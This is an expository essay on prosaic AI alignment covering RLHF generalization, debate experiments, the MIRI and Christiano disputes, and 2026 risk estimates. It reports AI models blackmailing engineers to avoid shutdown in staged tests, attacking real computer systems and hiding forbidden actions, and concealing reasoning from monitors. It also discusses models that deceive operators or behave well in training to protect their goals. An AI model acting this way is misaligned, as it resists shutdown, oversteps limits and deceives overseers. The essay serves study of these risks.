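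Good behaviour in conversation has not always carried over to other settings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recalls earlier experiments in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. According to the newsletter item *How Anthropic aligns its models*, Anthropic traced this behaviour in its Claude models to pretraining rather than to a faulty reward. The usual RLHF data consisted of chats and did not cover situations where a model uses tools and acts on its own.

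Adding examples of the missing situations turned out to be a poor remedy. When Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test but not on separate audits. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut their own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

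Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They added a stage between pretraining and alignment training in which a model reads synthetic documents about the principles it should follow. Two models that then went through identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. So examples of good behaviour do not by themselves determine what a model learns from them. Christiano pointed to this gap in his exchange with Turner about choosing rewards, and developers can now partly close it with midtraining.

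These successes may not be typical. Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, seven months after the same company published *Teaching Claude Why*. The team's view was that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which shows that the right training can generalize, but Lindsey's judgement is broader. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that they were not allowed to take.

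### Does debate help when the judge is weaker?

Irving and colleagues had no superhuman AI to test, so they used debaters who knew more than the judge rather than debaters who reasoned better. Later experiments suggest that this made debate look stronger than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies often found no benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

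That paper tested debate on programming and logic problems, with a strong model proposing an answer, another model criticizing it and a weaker model judging. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It made no difference in two pairings of models, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points after it saw a criticism. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, and a single criticism gave most of the benefit with fewer resources.

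The problem with a superhuman critic would be checking its claims, not the fact that it is better than the judge. A judge who starts trusting the critic instead of checking is like the people watching the vault camera, who can't tell whether what they see is real.

Other experiments also give mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the people, especially those who were less confident. Its effect on the accuracy of weaker AI judges ranged from a significant improvement to a decline. The results with people are encouraging for Christiano's original plan, in which people do the judging, but human time is expensive, so developers would want AI judges for most of the work.

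*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AIs work through their disagreement together, step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with cooperation than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The results come from one pair of advising models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both far behind the best systems of late 2026. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for debate, because the program most needs a method for judges much weaker than the AIs they oversee.

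### Does any method meet the three demands?

None of these methods yet meets all of the program's requirements, though RLHF comes closest on two of them. It has worked with very different systems, from simulated robots to language models, and it is cheap enough that companies adopted it for commercial reasons. But people's ability to judge a system's outputs still limits it, and the behavior it teaches does not reliably carry over to new situations.

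Debate and amplification could in principle work with any system that can answer questions, and a single round of criticism takes fairly few resources. Researchers don't yet know whether these methods will keep working as AI improves. They need to know the right answers to score an experiment, so they mostly test oversight on problems that someone can already check. They can make the judge artificially weak, but a weak judge facing a model from 2025 only roughly approximates a person facing a superintelligence.

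Overseers may be losing one of their best sources of evidence, the reasoning that models write out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team is therefore working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These tools might eventually reveal information that a model has but leaves out of its output, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

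## Can prosaic AGI be aligned, and does trying to align it help?

When Christiano published the essay, the best-known doubters of his plan worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI. He reported that some of them thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought people would have to understand intelligence far better to build a safe AGI, and that humanity would be in deep trouble if somebody built AGI before then.

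Jessica Taylor, who had discussed the question with both sides, described a choice between two kinds of AGI. "Messy" AGI comes from an automatic search, such as gradient descent, that keeps whatever performs well, while "principled" AGI is based on a theory of good reasoning, something like probability theory. Prosaic AGI is messy, so Christiano was betting that people could align a system whose inner workings nobody had designed.

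### Why MIRI wanted a theory first

The two sides shared most of their fears. Both thought that a very intelligent system could have worthless goals, that it would gather resources and deceive its operators by default, and that patching failures one at a time would lead to new ones. They disagreed about what could justify trusting such a system.

Taylor illustrated MIRI's answer with minimax, a classic method for playing games such as chess. The program considers each possible move, assumes the opponent will make the best reply, and picks the move that leaves it best off. A person can follow these steps to see why the program moved as it did. MIRI hoped for an idealized account of intelligence that would make AGI explainable in the same way. A trained network provides no such account. It may predict which mathematical statements are true without showing anyone how to reason about unproved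 ones. Its makers would need some other reason to believe that it is aligned, and MIRI found it hard to imagine one.

The worry is greatest for work that nobody can score. Taylor thought a system could be trained on questions whose answers people can grade with less than about two weeks of labour. On harder questions, the system has to rely on rules of reasoning that it learned from easier ones. Such rules exist, since scientists make predictions about galaxies that nobody can visit. But when a search finds a good reasoner by testing it on small tasks, the tests check only its answers to those tasks, and the reasoner may have aims of its own. Christiano mostly agreed, and he favoured theoretical work on this problem.

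MIRI's *AGI ruin* calls alignment "lethally difficult" even without requiring ideal goals or proof. The concern is that an AGI that doesn't ultimately care about human welfare will very likely want to disempower people if it gets the chance.

Christiano put more trust in learning, which had often beaten attempts to formalize how people think. Good reasoning may be as messy as biology. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field, so they were unlikely to be the first to invent a better kind of AI. The leading systems of 2026 all came from training. This supports his view of how people would build AI, but it does not answer MIRI's question about what would justify trusting the result.

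### How much extra would alignment cost?

Wei Dai thought both sides were too optimistic. He expected aligned AI to take more resources than unaligned AI, though he did not say that aligning it was impossible. A system that serves complicated and partly unknown human values is more complex than one with a simple goal, so it is harder to design, code, maintain and secure. For example, an attacker could try to manipulate a human controller at the centre of the system. Each new version also has to preserve the values.

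Christiano replied that he expected alignment to take extra work, but hoped that this work would grow more slowly than the work that goes into the system itself. As an illustration, the table compares an alignment method that takes N/5 units of work with one that takes √N, where N is the work that goes into the system.

| Work on the system (N) | Extra work if it is N/5 | Extra work if it is √N |
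|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 100 (1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 (20%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |

In the right-hand column, the overhead of alignment becomes negligible for the largest projects, which matter most. Christiano wanted a recipe like this for each line of AI research, one that would turn the hardware, network designs and training algorithms the research produced into an aligned system that could compete with an unaligned one.

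Dai objected that a recipe for aligning technique A and another for aligning technique B might not work for a system that combines them. Christiano planned to deal with combinations as they came up, starting with those that developers seemed likely to use. He also described a case he might not be able to handle, in which a translation program builds a model of how people judge translations and then searches for the translation that the model rates highest. He said this "could well be an insurmountable obstruction", in which case his most ambitious goal would be impossible.

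### Does a doubter have to rule out every method?

Christiano's main reply to MIRI was that to show nobody can solve a problem, you have to rule out every method that anyone might think of. He compared this to showing that nobody can break into a computer system. No argument that prosaic alignment was infeasible came close to that standard, so he thought nobody should be confident that it was infeasible.

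He was right about that, but it gives less comfort than it seems to. If it is false that every method fails, then at least one method works. It does not follow that anyone will find the method in time, or that it will be cheap enough for developers to adopt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a good method exists, a 50% chance that researchers find it in time if it does, and a 60% chance that it is then cheap enough. The chance of success is

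0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27

These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can reject MIRI's claim and still put the chance of failure at about three in four. Confidence that researchers will find a solution in time requires separate evidence, which the essay does not provide.

The comparison with computer security also weakens the case for optimism. Anyone who declares a superhuman AI safe to release is claiming that it will not do serious harm in any situation it meets, including those that nobody tested. Taylor noticed a similar difficulty in Christiano's program, which has to work for whatever technique developers end up using, when it might be far easier to find one good design. She still leaned towards his approach, because she thought that if it was doomed, researchers would probably run into a clear obstacle.

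Such an obstacle would be worth finding. If prosaic alignment is infeasible, developers cannot quickly catch up on alignment after building AGI, and people will have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano thought that serious talk about coordination among AI researchers would probably require very strong evidence that prosaic alignment is infeasible.

Dai doubted that anyone could show alignment to be impossible. He thought that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible programs, so the obstacles would be time and money. If researchers showed that one design was hopeless, other people would assume that a different one would work. Christiano answered that it would be enough to show that a particular line of research was dangerous, because people could then avoid it or take other precautions. He expected to find either a method or a reason why there wasn't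 one. But if a method exists and takes too long to develop, as Dai suggested it might, researchers would find neither in time.

### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading MIRI researcher, later turned these general doubts into objections to capability amplification in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He asked how a large group of assistants could stay aligned when each works for a day and sees only a fragment of the problem. If thousands of decent people each carried out a few steps of an enormous calculation without knowing what it was for, their decency would have no effect on the result.

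Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. But he thought misalignment came from specific processes that optimize for something people do not want. He planned to start with weak agents that contained no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat.

Yudkowsky also pointed out how little a test can show. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, but Yudkowsky thought that only a superintelligence could produce one, and that a rougher imitation might not be trustworthy.

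Christiano did not think perfect imitation was plausible either. He relied on an overseer that was smarter than the AI in training and had some insight into its thinking, and on ways to find the situations in which the AI would behave worst. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. He and Yudkowsky also agreed that a solution could not slow an AI down much. Yudkowsky estimated that one scheme they had discussed would slow an AI down a millionfold, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly too much.

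The discussion underneath returned to the comparison with evolution, which optimized humans for reproductive fitness without making that their aim. Yudkowsky had told the podcaster Sam Harris that he expected the same result from any way of making general intelligence that resembled today's methods. Christiano thought the analogy showed that the problem existed but gave little evidence of how hard it was, because evolution made no effort to avoid it. Human trainers can create situations in which the goal they want and the goals they fear lead to different behaviour. They can also train a new AI with help from one that is almost as capable. He also thought it would be easier to breed a species for docility than for devotion to some complicated goal.

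One forum user guessed Yudkowsky would answer that a learning system powerful enough to produce the first trusted helper is already powerful enough to go wrong. If so, Christiano's gradual approach depends on getting that first step right.

### A plan for a short-sighted AI

evhub (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, offered a different route. (The name belongs to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.) The plan begins with a "myopic" AI, which cares only about its next output and not about what happens afterwards. Its goal might be to give the answer that a person would reach with help from a vast tree of assistants. It would have to think about distant consequences to get the answer right, but it would have no stake in them. According to evhub, it would therefore have no reason to deceive anyone.

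Yudkowsky compared this first step to putting a bell on a cat, since the rest of the plan was easy to discuss once somebody had done it. He expected that a useful AI would have to design something like microscopic machines that act over hours or days. Designing them requires far-sighted planning, whatever the AI supposedly cares about.

Another user, dxu, put the objection as a dilemma. If the AI faithfully imitates a far-sighted reasoner, it will also imitate any tendency to deceive. If the imitation is poor, it will probably lose the abilities that made the reasoner worth imitating. evhub proposed imitating something that would not deceive people. The tree of assistants seemed safe to evhub, but probably not capable enough, so the AI would need a more powerful goal that was still safe, which brings back much of the original problem.

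### Has the hard part arrived?

Four years later, evhub was more worried about training that rewards the opposite of myopia. The November 2025 post that called most current models "pretty well aligned" also explains that this is weak evidence about later models, because developers can correct a fault and check again only while people can still judge what a model has done.

Models have already misbehaved for reasons their developers did not intend, but so far this has been easy to catch, because the models wrote down their bad reasoning and researchers could provoke the behaviour in staged tests. evhub sees signs that models are getting better at recognizing tests, which would weaken Christiano's idea of training them on situations that reveal such problems.

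At the start of 2024, evhub had estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three causes:

| Cause | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| RL brings out a misaligned character that the pretrained model can imitate | 10–15% | Has happened, in forms that are easy to detect |
| RL on long real-world tasks creates an agent with long-term goals of its own | 20–25% | Most concerning, and developers have barely met it |

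The last of these resembles the essay's profit-maximizing organization. Developers who train an AI to run a business over a long period reward it for gathering money and influence. An agent with its own long-term goals then has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals, and rewarding good results no longer corrects it.

*Alignment is not solved* gives a similar account of the problem ahead. It reports that its research team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight (methods for judging work that is too hard for an unaided human to check) but made little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers.

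### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these as subjective estimates that take everything into account, so they include the chance that progress slows down or that precautions work. They also imply that he expected the danger to grow. If the first year passes safely, the risk over the next two is

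1 − 0.85/0.96 ≈ 11%

or nearly 6% a year.

His first reason was that AI might soon do all of the research needed to improve AI, and six months of that could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the Transformer. His second was that companies train agents to earn as much reward as they can, and recent incidents suggested to him that this can lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He called for national and international coordination to begin without waiting for proof that alignment was infeasible.

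In the interview *Paul Christiano*, published in November, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the risk that AIs would take over or disempower humanity within 6–12 months. Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down.

This does not show that his estimate had more than doubled since September, because the wording and the 12-month period are different and the November answer is only approximate. A risk of 4% could also count as "more like" 10%, since 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

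Christiano separately estimated a chance of about one in three that superintelligence will arrive within a year if development does not slow, which is a forecast about capability, not harm. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This judgement is about each approach on its own, once superintelligence exists, so it does not mean that he expects humanity to lose. If two methods each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one works. The failures may well not be independent, because many methods depend on people being able to tell when something has gone wrong. Christiano hopes that AIs will work out a better solution as they improve.

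### Does work on prosaic alignment do good?

People who take these risks seriously disagree about whether to work on alignment at AI companies. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the strategy he calls "SURA", in which companies and employees stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He prefers a global pause in AI development but wants strong alignment teams in case there isn't one. Companies that took the danger seriously could then stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead over less careful rivals, six months for example, to do alignment research with help from very advanced AIs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

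*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) sets out the case against prosaic alignment. Companies have to align a model before they can deploy it, so alignment researchers help them move faster. If the methods then fail on superintelligence, the researchers have brought the danger closer without reducing it. They may also prevent smaller failures that would have frightened people into a pause. Defenders answer that some of the lessons may carry over to superintelligence, and that the work should at least make it safe to use models one or two generations more advanced, which could help with the remaining research.

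Halberstadt sides with the defenders but doubts that the methods will carry over. Halberstadt thinks that if humanity survives without a slowdown, it will almost certainly be because someone asked a descendant of today's models to solve alignment. Today's methods only have to last until then, so even an improvement from 90% to 99% would be worthwhile. Suppose these figures are the chance that a model behaves well in each dangerous situation. Over 20 such situations, the chance of no failure rises from 12% to 82%. Over 1,000, it is close to zero either way. The improvement is therefore valuable during a short transition to something better, but not if people rely on these models indefinitely.

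Much therefore depends on whether AI can solve alignment and whether people can recognize a solution. Halberstadt finds the proof of the Riemann hypothesis encouraging, but mathematicians can check a proof step by step. No comparable test exists for a proposal to align a superintelligence, although Halberstadt hopes that theorists can break the problem into mathematical questions. evhub also wants AI to do most of this research, but warns that people must first align the AI researcher, and must also study the hard problems themselves to be able to judge its work.

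Critics expect a company with a badly aligned model to delay its release, but Halberstadt expects the company to use quick fixes that seem to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations, because so much money depends on the release. Another user, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, asked what would follow if prosaic alignment already consisted of such fixes. Halberstadt replied that the argument would fail if every method left equally capable models equally aligned, but called that idea blatantly false. Anthropic's experiments with advice on ethical dilemmas, in which the choice of training made a large difference, support Halberstadt. But companies adopted RLHF partly because it made their products more useful, which supports the critics' claim that alignment work speeds up deployment.

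It is also unclear whether more visible failures would lead to a pause. The incidents that alarmed Christiano have not stopped development, though a worse one might. Not all alignment work hides failures, either. Some researchers deliberately create misaligned models to study them, and evhub values this partly because it can persuade others that the hard problems are real. The critics' objection applies more to work that only removes embarrassing behaviour from a product.

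Halberstadt's advice about jobs depends on who would fill them. If an equally skilled person who worries less about catastrophe would take the job, a boycott slows nothing down and leaves the company with one fewer employee who is worried. A commenter, RationalElf, replied that some jobs stay empty or go to weaker candidates. And if the replacement would be just as good, a worried researcher could do more elsewhere, such as at METR, an independent evaluator.

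Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, show that the disagreement can narrow. They privately exchanged statements, revised them in response to each other, and reported that their positions had "converged a lot". In a comment on Halberstadt's post the next day, Herd wrote that people should work on both alignment and a slowdown, since each improves the chance of survival in different futures. He thought that alignment research had a large potential benefit and interfered only a little with efforts to slow AI down. Critics who expect alignment research to prevent a pause would dispute that it interferes so little.
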